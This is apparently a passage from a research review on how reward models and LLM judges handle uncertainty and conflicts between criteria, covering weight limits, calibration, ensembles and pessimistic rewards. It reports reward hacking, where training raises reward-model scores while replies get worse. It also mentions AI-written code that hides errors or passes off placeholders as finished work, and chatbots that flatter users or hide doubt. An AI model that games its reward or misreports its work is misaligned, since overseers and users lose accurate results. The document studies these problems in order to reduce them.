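A hospital that can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits for them. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of such limits using HUMAINE, a dataset from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). More than 23,000 people in the United States and Britain each talked to two anonymous chatbots at once about a topic of their choice. They then chose the better one or called a tie on each of four criteria: task performance, communication style, smoothness of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. They also named an overall winner.

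Pan and colleagues required each criterion's weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. If one chatbot wins on three criteria and the other on one, the first chatbot's worst-case margin is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the first wins. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on one, its worst-case margin is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and the comparison stays open. On these scores, the limits therefore settle every three-against-one conflict but no other comparison that dominance leaves open.

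| Rule | Comparisons decided | Verdicts that contradict the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight between 0.2 and 0.4 | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| The same, with more weight allowed on safety | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal weights, any lead wins | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Dominance settled far more comparisons than the number of possible patterns would suggest, partly because people often saw no difference on a criterion. Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of the judgments on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of the judgments on the overall winner.

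The limits on the weights settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. The error rate on these comparisons was 3.9%, compared with 0.9% on those settled by dominance. The difference barely shows in the combined rate of 1.0% because so few of the verdicts are new. A developer who adds a trade-off should therefore measure errors separately on the comparisons it newly settles.

In the third row of the table, Pan and colleagues let safety's weight rise to 0.55, kept the others at 0.40 or less, and lowered the minimum weight to 0.10. If three criteria oppose safety, their worst-case lead is now 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and the comparison stays open. If three criteria oppose communication style, their worst-case lead is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the majority wins. Of the 756 comparisons, 518 had a winner under these weights, and the 238 in which safety alone opposed the majority stayed open.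 Under equal weights, the majority leads by 0.5 in all 756, so no threshold on the equal-weight score could separate the two groups.

### Learning the weights from a few comparisons

People who find it hard to state limits on weights can often say which of two replies they prefer. Their answers narrow the range of possible weights, just as a system's own choices do. Suppose the hospital's answers to two such comparisons put the weight on accuracy between 0.44 and 0.57.

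These two answers establish that a reply with 7 and 4 beats one with 5 and 5, because that is true whenever accuracy has a weight of more than a third. They don't settle A against B, because the weight at which those two tie, 0.5, is still within the possible range. The hospital could settle that pair by judging it directly.

Pan and colleagues tried this on 80 MultiPref raters. They used up to four of each rater's earlier conflicts to narrow the weights, then tested the result on later comparisons. For 78 raters, some set of weights fitted all the answers. The method fell back on dominance for the other two, whose answers no set of weights fitted.

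The narrower weights decided 110 comparisons that dominance had left open, or 2.3% of the total. Of these, 106 had a clear overall preference, and the verdict contradicted it in 16, an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. With only 106 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. This error rate is much better than guessing would give, but too high for many uses.

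Asking more questions didn't help. When the method used up to eight earlier conflicts per rater, no set of weights fitted the answers of four raters. It decided 98 new comparisons and again got 16 wrong. A likely explanation is that people don't apply the same weights to every prompt. A rater may care more about harmlessness in a question about medicines than in one about poetry, so answers to one kind of question would give misleading limits for the other. A few careless answers would also make the limits misleading.

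### The cost of leaving comparisons open

Withholding a winner avoids an unjustified verdict, but a choice may still have to be made, as when a patient has asked a question and needs one of the replies. Dominance left open 22% of the HUMAINE comparisons and about 30% of the decisions in the MultiPref test.

Equal weights can still predict a person's preference when a comparison is open. In HUMAINE, 2,222 comparisons had a leader under equal weights but no winner when each weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Among those where the person had a clear overall preference, equal weights matched it 87% of the time. However, these comparisons made up 8% of the equal-weight verdicts and 54% of the errors. Withholding a winner makes sense if a mistake does much more harm than a delay, or if someone can review the open cases. Otherwise, equal weights may be the better policy, provided the developer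 states the assumption that the criteria matter equally.

Passing the case to a person helps only if that person can settle the trade-off. A reviewer without guidance will weigh the criteria in their own way, as annotators do, and the seven split pairs in MultiPref suggest that another reviewer might choose differently. The hospital would benefit more from deciding once on the range of weights than from getting hundreds of separate verdicts.

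Existing tools offer little support for this kind of deferral. In Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric framework, a judge can answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer chooses how that answer affects the total score. But if the judge can assess every criterion and the results conflict, the framework still returns a single weighted score.

### Vetoes and priorities

Weighted sums also can't represent every reasonable policy, even with a range of weights. Suppose the hospital would never send a reply that scores below 4 for accuracy. One reply scores 3 for accuracy and 10 for kindness, and reply B scores 5 on both. With accuracy weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the inaccurate reply leads by 0.1 to 2.9 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the inaccurate reply is the supported winner under the rule, even though the hospital would never send it.

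The same problem appears in medical rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited a chatbot's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them with a weighted sum. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points.

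Strict priority, unlike a veto, follows the lexicographic rule. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) defines this rule as letting a lower-ranked criterion matter only if the options tie on all the higher ones. When accuracy ranks above kindness and both get whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1 reproduces the rule only if accuracy's weight is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the scores can differ by any fraction, no fixed positive weight on kindness is small enough to guarantee this priority.

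Some reward designs add vetoes explicitly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion as essential or additional. A response gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise gets the usual weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. Under this grouping, naming an extra item raised the score much less than under the plain sum, and an unnecessary risky test, which the plain sum had not penalized, lowered it by 5.8 points. The group scores are still added together, so a strong result in one group can make up for a failure in another.

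A developer can combine a veto with permitted weights by removing the unacceptable replies first and comparing the rest. Criteria that interact need a richer model; kindness, for example, may matter more when the news is bad. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) extends the method to such cases and shows that allowing for interactions can leave more comparisons open. Any conclusion that holds under the richer model also holds under a simpler one nested within it, but not the reverse.

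### Who sets the permitted weights?

Choosing the range of permitted weights is itself a value judgment. For the same scores, accuracy weights from 0.3 to 0.7 leave the choice between replies A and B open, while a range of 0.55 to 0.7 makes A the winner and a range of 0.3 to 0.45 makes B the winner. A developer who wants a particular winner can nearly always find a plausible range that supports it, and describing that winner as "supported by every permitted weighting" makes the result sound more objective than it is.

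Data can inform the choice but not replace it. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, developers currently get single weights from rubric designers, preference data, correlations between criteria or adjustments during training. A range covering all four results would show how much the weights depend on the method. It wouldn't show that the hospital should accept any of those weights, especially if its values have no common measure.

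The scales and the list of criteria need the same scrutiny. The scales affect how much each criterion counts, and if the rubric omits whether a reply respects the patient's privacy, no range of weights can account for it. Pan and colleagues accept that agreement across all permitted weights doesn't make the trade-offs legitimate or the criteria complete, and that the people affected by an application still need a justification for both. In the hospital's case, someone responsible for patient care should therefore set the range before seeing which replies would win under it.

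## What form should the reported uncertainty take, and how can it be checked?

Once the hospital has set a range of weights, the reward model can report its result in several ways. The table compares seven possible reports on reply A, which scored 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness. Some of them also compare it with reply B, which scored 5 on both. The figures come from the methods described earlier, and the fifth row uses accuracy weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

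| Report | What the reader learns | What it leaves out | Cause of conflict it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 5 | A's average | Any sign of a conflict | None of the four |
| A scores 5, give or take 3 | How far off the average may be | That no rating was near 5 | Noisy ratings |
| A is near 8 or near 2, with equal chances | That a middling value is unlikely | Which signal gave which value | A signal that measures the wrong thing, or people who disagree |
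| A scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness | Where A is strong and weak | How to choose between A and B | A missing trade-off |
| A's lead over B is between −1.2 and +1.2 | Whether the permitted weights settle the choice | The separate scores and any errors in them | A partly known trade-off |
| Kindness ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are all acceptable | Which ratings a reasonable person could give | How common each rating is | People who read the criterion differently |
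| A is more accurate and B is kinder, so A wins if accuracy counts for more than half | The conflict and the premise that would settle it | A number that training can use directly | A missing trade-off |

The second and third reports are suitable when two judges rate the same criterion, but they would mislead a reader if the 8 were for accuracy and the 2 were for kindness.

A two-peaked distribution also needs a label, because it can mean two things. Half of the patients may rate the reply 8 and half 2, which a developer can check by asking more patients. Or one of two judges may be wrong and nobody knows which, in which case the developer has to find the faulty judge.

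A reward model can combine several of these reports, for example by giving each criterion's score with an error bar and adding the sentence in the last row. A few lines of code can generate that sentence from the scores. This is safer than having an LLM judge explain its own choice, since GPT-6.1-sol often left out the premise behind its verdict.

### Marking every reasonable rating

To learn which ratings are acceptable, developers need to let raters mark more than one. Most rating tasks force a single choice, so the result depends on how raters choose when two ratings seem reasonable.

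Suppose 100 people judge whether reply A is kind. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 40 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If everyone has to choose one answer, the people who would accept either could all pick "no", giving 20 "yes" and 80 "no", or all pick "yes", giving 60 "yes" and 40 "no". In both cases, 60 people find "yes" reasonable. An LLM judge's ratings could match the 20/40/40 split exactly and still seem to disagree with people's, just because the judge picks the other answer when either is acceptable.

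Researchers measured the effect with eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models rated items both by picking one option and by marking every reasonable one. The human ratings contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated which options people would have marked as reasonable. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, if the undecided 40 settle on "no", this chance is 40 out of 80, or 0.5. For the fluency of summaries, the models' own values for this chance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, so they differed in how they resolved doubtful cases.

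The researchers then used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, and tested how well that judge filtered outputs and estimated how many had a given property. Judges picked by their agreement with people on forced choices did up to 31% worse than judges picked by their agreement on sets of acceptable ratings. For fluency, one forced-choice measure led to picking GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. That choice added 0.28 to the error of the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

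The 31% is a worst case, and on some tasks both approaches picked the same judge. It also depends on simulated human views, with the same chance of accepting a second option for every item in a task. However, the researchers needed both kinds of rating for only 100 items to correct the remaining forced choices and pick judges almost as well as with complete data. Developers can also avoid some of the problem by adding a "tie" or "maybe" option and defining exactly when to use it.

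### Why a majority label punishes an honest split

The usual test of stated probabilities is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps. This requires a correct answer for every item, and developers commonly treat the majority vote as that answer.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs of replies, and in each pair 70% of patients prefer the first reply. A model that reflects this split gives the first reply a 70% chance every time. If the developer labels each pair with the majority preference, the first reply wins all 100, so the model is right 100% of the time at 70% confidence, and its calibration error is 0.30. A model that gives the first reply a 100% chance every time has an error of 0. If the developer instead labels each pair by asking one random patient, the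 first reply wins about 70 times. The error is then close to 0 for the model that predicts 70% and about 0.30 for the model that predicts 100%.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. It compared RoBERTa, a language model, with an "oracle" that reports the exact split of human votes.

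| | Calibration error against the majority | Average distance from the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The distance in the last column is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, a prediction of 70–30 is 0.2 away from a vote of 50–50. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number before they become probabilities. It removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to people's votes. The oracle scored worst of the three on the standard measure.

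Tuning a model on majority labels can even make its probabilities worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which labels split 70–30 in one of three groups of examples and agree in the other two. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling made the model more confident because the majority labels omit the 30% minority.

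The solution is to tune and test on individual labels. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn label per example worked as well as the full distribution on all four of their benchmarks, two of which used synthetic annotations. This works because, over many examples, random labels appear in the same proportions as the opinions behind them. A hospital with a budget for 1,000 judgments could ask one patient about each of 1,000 pairs, instead of collecting five judgments on each pair to find the majority.

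### Scoring distributions and intervals

Good calibration isn't enough, because a model can be right on average without identifying the contested cases. Suppose patients split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 50–50 on the other half. A model that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

Proper scoring rules detect this. Under these rules, a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score. For a choice between two replies, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the example, always saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while saying 90% and 50% for the right pairs gives 0.17.

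Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used the Brier score, a logarithmic score and total variation to assess predictions of how severe online abuse is, using comments with five human labels each. A model trained on the distribution of labels beat the baselines on all three measures. For a comment that split the annotators two to three, a temperature-scaled baseline put most of its probability on one answer, while the distribution-trained model roughly followed the split. Training on distributions also made the LLM judges in *Judging with Confidence* less sensitive to the order in which the replies appeared.

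With few labels per item, even a perfect prediction will look wrong. If opinion is evenly split, the share of votes for either side will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.19 with five random votes and 0.04 with 100. To find out what score is realistic, Baan and colleagues treated random samples of 20 votes as if they were a model's predictions of all 100. RoBERTa's largest errors were much bigger than those of the samples, so a shortage of votes couldn't explain them.

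Error bars need to be tested for coverage, which is how often the interval contains the correct score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried nine ways of building 90% intervals around the scores of three LLM judges. All nine use conformal prediction, as URW does, but they use it to set an interval's width based on the judge's errors on examples with known ratings. Average coverage approached 90% as the number of these examples grew. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) explains that conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the earlier examples.

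A method can pass this test and still give unhelpful intervals for contested replies. If a fifth of replies are contested, a method that covers every uncontested reply but only half of the contested ones still has 90% coverage overall. Developers should therefore measure coverage separately for contested replies. They should also report the width of the intervals, because on a 0-to-10 scale, an interval from 0 to 10 always contains the score.

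The choice of "correct score" matters as much here as it does for calibration. If half of the patients rate reply B's kindness 9 and half rate it 1, an interval from 4 to 6 contains the average but no patient's rating. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on skin conditions in which sets of possible diagnoses were calibrated on majority labels and fell up to 10% short of their target coverage of individual experts' labels.

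A developer can test the interval over permitted weights by changing the weight the system is told to use and checking whether its choice changes correctly. For example, the system should choose reply A when told that accuracy counts for 0.6, choose reply B when told 0.4, and leave the comparison undecided when given no weight. Coverage can't test this interval because there may be no true weight for it to contain.

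### Benchmarks with several right answers

Most reward model benchmarks have one right answer per prompt, so they can't test how a model handles equally good replies. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

The score for this subset combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and violet 5.0, 4.2 and 3.9, and the wrong answer brown 3.0. It passes the first test because brown scores lowest, but it fails the second because violet leads brown by only 0.9 while red leads violet by 1.1. A chatbot trained on these rewards would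 gain more by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet.

In the 2025 results, the best model overall scored 81.2 on this subset, and the other leading models ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 and 62.4 with one preference dataset each, and 87.6 with both datasets. Predicting a distribution seemed to help little, as a quantile reward model scored 83.2 and a single-score model of the same size and family scored 82.6.

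The subset tests whether models treat equivalent answers alike, not whether they recognise a conflict. A model that gives replies A and B a total of 5 each would pass a test of equal scores without showing that one is accurate and the other kind. A better test would add the slightly warmer reply A′, as in the sweetening test. A′ should beat any reply truly equal to A, but it needn't beat B.

Later studies often leave ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset because it doesn't fit a setup in which judges pick the best of four responses. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also drops it, and counts any tie for first place on the remaining prompts as a mistake. Under that rule, a judge that rates all four responses equally scores 0%, while one that picks at random scores 25%. The rule is reasonable when one response is clearly correct, but a developer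 who uses it to select judges will favour those that always name a winner.

### What judges encode beyond their scores

Some of the information missing from a judge's score may still be in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They recorded each judge's activations just before it gave a rating and used a sparse autoencoder to break them down into separate features.

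They then trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the median rating of three human experts from a few dozen of these features. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries not used to train the probes. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
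|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the differences for relevance are small enough that they could be due to chance. The gap on fluency is the most striking, but the instructions may explain part of it. The rubric required the judges to penalise capitalisation errors, and all the summaries were in lower case. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a median of 5 for fluency, while Gemma 3 matched the experts on only 13%. A probe trained on the experts' ratings can learn that they were more lenient. Haldar and colleagues checked this by also training a probe on the judge's output. This improved the judge's agreement with the experts, but the probe on the activations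 still did better.

The activations therefore contained information about quality that the scores left out. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the judges used this information when they chose a score. The probes also learned to predict the experts' median rating, which measures quality but not how much the experts disagreed. A developer could instead train a probe to predict the spread of ratings, but would need several ratings per reply and would still have to test the probe's predictions.

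A simpler internal signal is the probability a judge assigns to each possible rating. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a kindness rating of 2 and 40% to a rating of 5. Its most likely rating is 2, and its average is 3.2. Only the full set of probabilities shows that the judge's uncertainty was between 2 and 5.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, show how much information a single stated rating can leave out. They asked 12 LLM judges to rate the same responses ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted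 by their probabilities, broke these ties and raised accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. But Girrbach and colleagues excluded pairs that people considered tied, so the finer scores may also separate equally good responses.

So internal signals are worth recording, but they aren't automatically more reliable than what the judge says. The rating probabilities show how likely the judge is to give each rating, which may not match the spread of human opinion. A probe can't find the hospital's trade-off between accuracy and kindness in the activations if the hospital has never made one.

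### A separate reward for admitting uncertainty

Chatbots also express uncertainty to users, for instance by telling a patient that a test result may be a false positive. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) argues that a single reward may discourage such warnings. A low score could mean that a reply was false, or just that an expression of doubt interrupted the conversation. If training doesn't distinguish these reasons, the chatbot may learn to sound certain. Parris proposes separate rewards for factual matters, practical usefulness, format and the disclosure of uncertainty. The last would be protected, so that a gain on the other three can't make up for hiding a doubt.

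The evidence for this is indirect. Parris draws analogies with institutions, such as hospitals that pursue patient satisfaction at the expense of correct diagnoses, and cites earlier findings that chatbots flatter users and that training on human feedback can harm calibration. Parris also noticed that AI-written software often hid errors or presented placeholders as finished code, but says that this has several possible causes and doesn't prove the theory. Parris predicts, among other things, better calibration and more open admissions of doubt with little loss of helpfulness, but tests none of the predictions. One proposed measure is expected calibration error, but if researchers computed it against majority labels, it would penalize honest reports of a split.

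The main objection is that the four rewards must still produce one decision. Suppose one reply scores 9 for facts and 3 for disclosing uncertainty, and another scores 6 and 8. To make one of them more likely, the training algorithm must weight the two rewards or give one priority. Parris criticises existing methods with several rewards for reintroducing the problem at this stage, but doesn't give a rule that avoids it. Protected status for the disclosure reward would favour the second reply, yet Parris also says that disclosing uncertainty shouldn't take precedence over being correct.

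A chatbot could also earn the fourth reward by hedging everything, a risk that Parris acknowledges. Rewarding the accuracy of stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule would reduce this risk, because a chatbot that always said "50%" would score worse than one whose probabilities matched the outcomes. This works only for claims that somebody can later check, such as whether a test result was a false positive, and not for judgments about how much kindness should have counted.

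## What happens when training acts on the uncertainty?

Uncertainty in a reward changes a chatbot's behaviour only if the training algorithm uses it. Most algorithms accept one number per reply, so developers usually subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the score.

They do this because training favours replies that the reward model overrates. The algorithm usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those it gave before training. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward model overrates a reply by 3 points, that reply becomes about 20 times too likely relative to the others at β = 1, and 1.35 times too likely at β = 10. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes,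 Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor, so it can grow very quickly as errors increase or β falls.

Researchers call the result overoptimisation or reward hacking. The reward model's scores keep rising while the replies get worse.

### Ensembles

One defence is to train several reward models and lower a reply's score when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose five models give a reply 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2. Mean optimisation uses the average, 6.8. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, 2. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which at λ = 0.5 gives 6.8 − 0.5 × 5.76 ≈ 3.9.

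Their five reward models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges, and the team flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles raised the final score given by the larger model by up to about 75% over a single reward model with the flipped labels, and by up to about 30% without them. The plain mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the chatbot's performance.

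Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got more mixed results with human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models separately and fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different replies from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

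Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N sampling with such an ensemble beat the original chatbot 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

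However, all the models in an ensemble could make the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual consistency made them shorter and removed many of the numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all their members scored them as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the chatbot's replies into areas far from the preference data where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

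Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a chatbot trained on its mean score performs more and more like one trained on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. This solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but any bias in the average remains. For example, suppose every model overrates lists by 2 points and adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 models shrinks the random error to 0.1, but the ensemble still overrates lists by 2, and the spread of its scores doesn't reflect that bias.

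### What the spread measures

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Two are kinds of ensemble. A third switches off random parts of a network and records how much the score changes, and the fourth calculates a margin of error for the network's final layer. When the error bars of two replies don't overlap, the comparison rewards a method for being right and penalises it for being wrong.

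No method was best in every setting. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it had already learned to score replies from about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper doesn't test the methods in reinforcement learning, so the method that did best in this comparison may not be the best at preventing overoptimisation.

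None of these methods directly detects a conflict between criteria. Suppose five reward models learn from the equal-weight average of accuracy and kindness, with plenty of data. All five give reply A (8 for accuracy, 2 for kindness) a score of 5, so the spread of their scores is zero. The spread is large only if some models learn accuracy and others learn kindness, and then it measures the conflict. Coste and colleagues' formulas work with either kind of spread, so a developer who applies them to scores for separate criteria will penalise conflict as if it were ignorance.

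### A formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers all three ensemble rules. Let p be the distribution of rewards that a reply might deserve. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence from p to do so. (KL(Q‖p) is the average of log(Q/p) under Q.) The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach for

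(average of r under Q) + β KL(Q‖p).

To find it, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p × e^(−r/β) / Z, which favours low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the opponent's total equals

β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The opponent therefore does best by choosing Q*, and the pessimistic reward is

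−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p.

If reply A's rewards of 8 and 2 are treated as equally likely, then at β = 1 the opponent puts 99.75% of the probability on the 2, and the formula gives −log((e^(−8) + e^(−2))/2), or about 2.7. At β = 10, moving probability carries a larger penalty, so the opponent puts only 65% on the 2, and the result is about 4.6. Reply B scores 5 on both criteria, so the opponent cannot lower its reward from 5.

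The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks towards zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). This approximation is exact if p is a bell curve. The last column below shows how likely the trained chatbot is to send A relative to B, compared with a chatbot trained on the mean score. It uses the same β for the pessimism and the KL penalty, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity.

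| β | Reply A, exact formula | Reply A, mean minus variance/(2β) | Relative chance of sending A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 4.56 | 4.55 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 4.96 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the variance shortcut gives A a reward of 0.5, lower than either of its scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but still recommend the shortcut for ensembles of three to ten models, which are too small to estimate the finer details of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

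The deduction comes from the decision to guard against the reward model's errors, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises A's reward to 7.3 at β = 1.

That decision makes sense if A is worth either 8 or 2 and nobody knows which. If A is known to be accurate but unkind, there is no error to guard against, but the formula still deducts 2.3 points at β = 1. The deduction then acts as a severe trade-off nobody chose between accuracy and kindness. A reply that scores 2 for kindness can't get more than 2.7 overall, however accurate it is. A poor reply that scores 3 on both criteria gets 3, so it beats A. A weighted sum would rank that reply above A only if kindness carried more than five-sixths of the total weight.

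A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty to each criterion's score before combining the scores. Suppose each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, every score loses 0.5. Reply A's scores become 7.5 and 1.5, and reply B's become 4.5 and 4.5. Both replies average 4.5, so they still tie, and the penalty reflects only the uncertainty in each score.

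### Should training avoid contested replies?

An image generator can lose the ability to make unconventional art when its reward favours whatever most people like. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that image reward models reject deliberately unconventional art even when the user asks for it. HPSv3, one of these models, gives Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images get 10 to 15.

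The team rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask for features such as blur, clashing colours or sad moods. They generated one image from each version and tested whether reward models picked the image that better fitted the unconventional request. A language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with human ratings. HPSv3 chose correctly 38% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, which match images to text and aren't trained on people's preferences, were right 91% and 97% of the time, so the requests weren't too hard to understand. In a second test with 2,928 unconventional photographs, HPSv3 scored a clean generated image of the same subject 5.9 points higher on average than the photograph, even though the request described the photograph's style.

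HPSv3 was trained only on image pairs with over 95% confidence among annotators. Guo and colleagues object that this discards the disagreements where unusual tastes would show up. They accept that a system may follow majority taste by default, but not when a user has asked for something else.

HPSv3 doesn't use a pessimistic reward, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties for disagreement. But such a penalty would probably also discourage unconventional work, because people tend to disagree about it. In the hospital's case, the penalty would make the chatbot less likely to give the plain answers that some patients want and others find cold.

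The argument for caution is strongest when a low score may mean serious harm. Ranking replies by the low end of their predicted scores, as in distributional preference learning, made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a similar benefit from discounting rewards when the members of an ensemble disagree or the annotators do. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. When Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations, safety violations stayed near zero with this method but rose almost in proportion to the noise with the others.

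These were small control tasks with three simulated annotators. Singha also assumes that the proxy reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. That is plausible if they are all trying to judge the same thing, such as whether an action is dangerous, but it doesn't hold if they want different things.

A penalty on conflict protects safety poorly, even when safety is one of the criteria. Suppose one reply scores 8 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 2 for safety and 8 for helpfulness. The pessimistic formula gives both 2.7 at β = 1 because it ignores which criterion each score belongs to. The hospital could instead rule out dangerous replies directly with a minimum safety score, which wouldn't penalize replies that are safe but unhelpful.

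### Keeping several kinds of reply

Training can also use uncertainty about which reward is right to produce varied replies. Developers often encourage variety with a bonus for randomness, but this leaves some probability on every reply, including very bad ones. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to encourage variety. The method draws a reward function at random, samples several replies from the chatbot, and counts only the reply that scores highest under that function.

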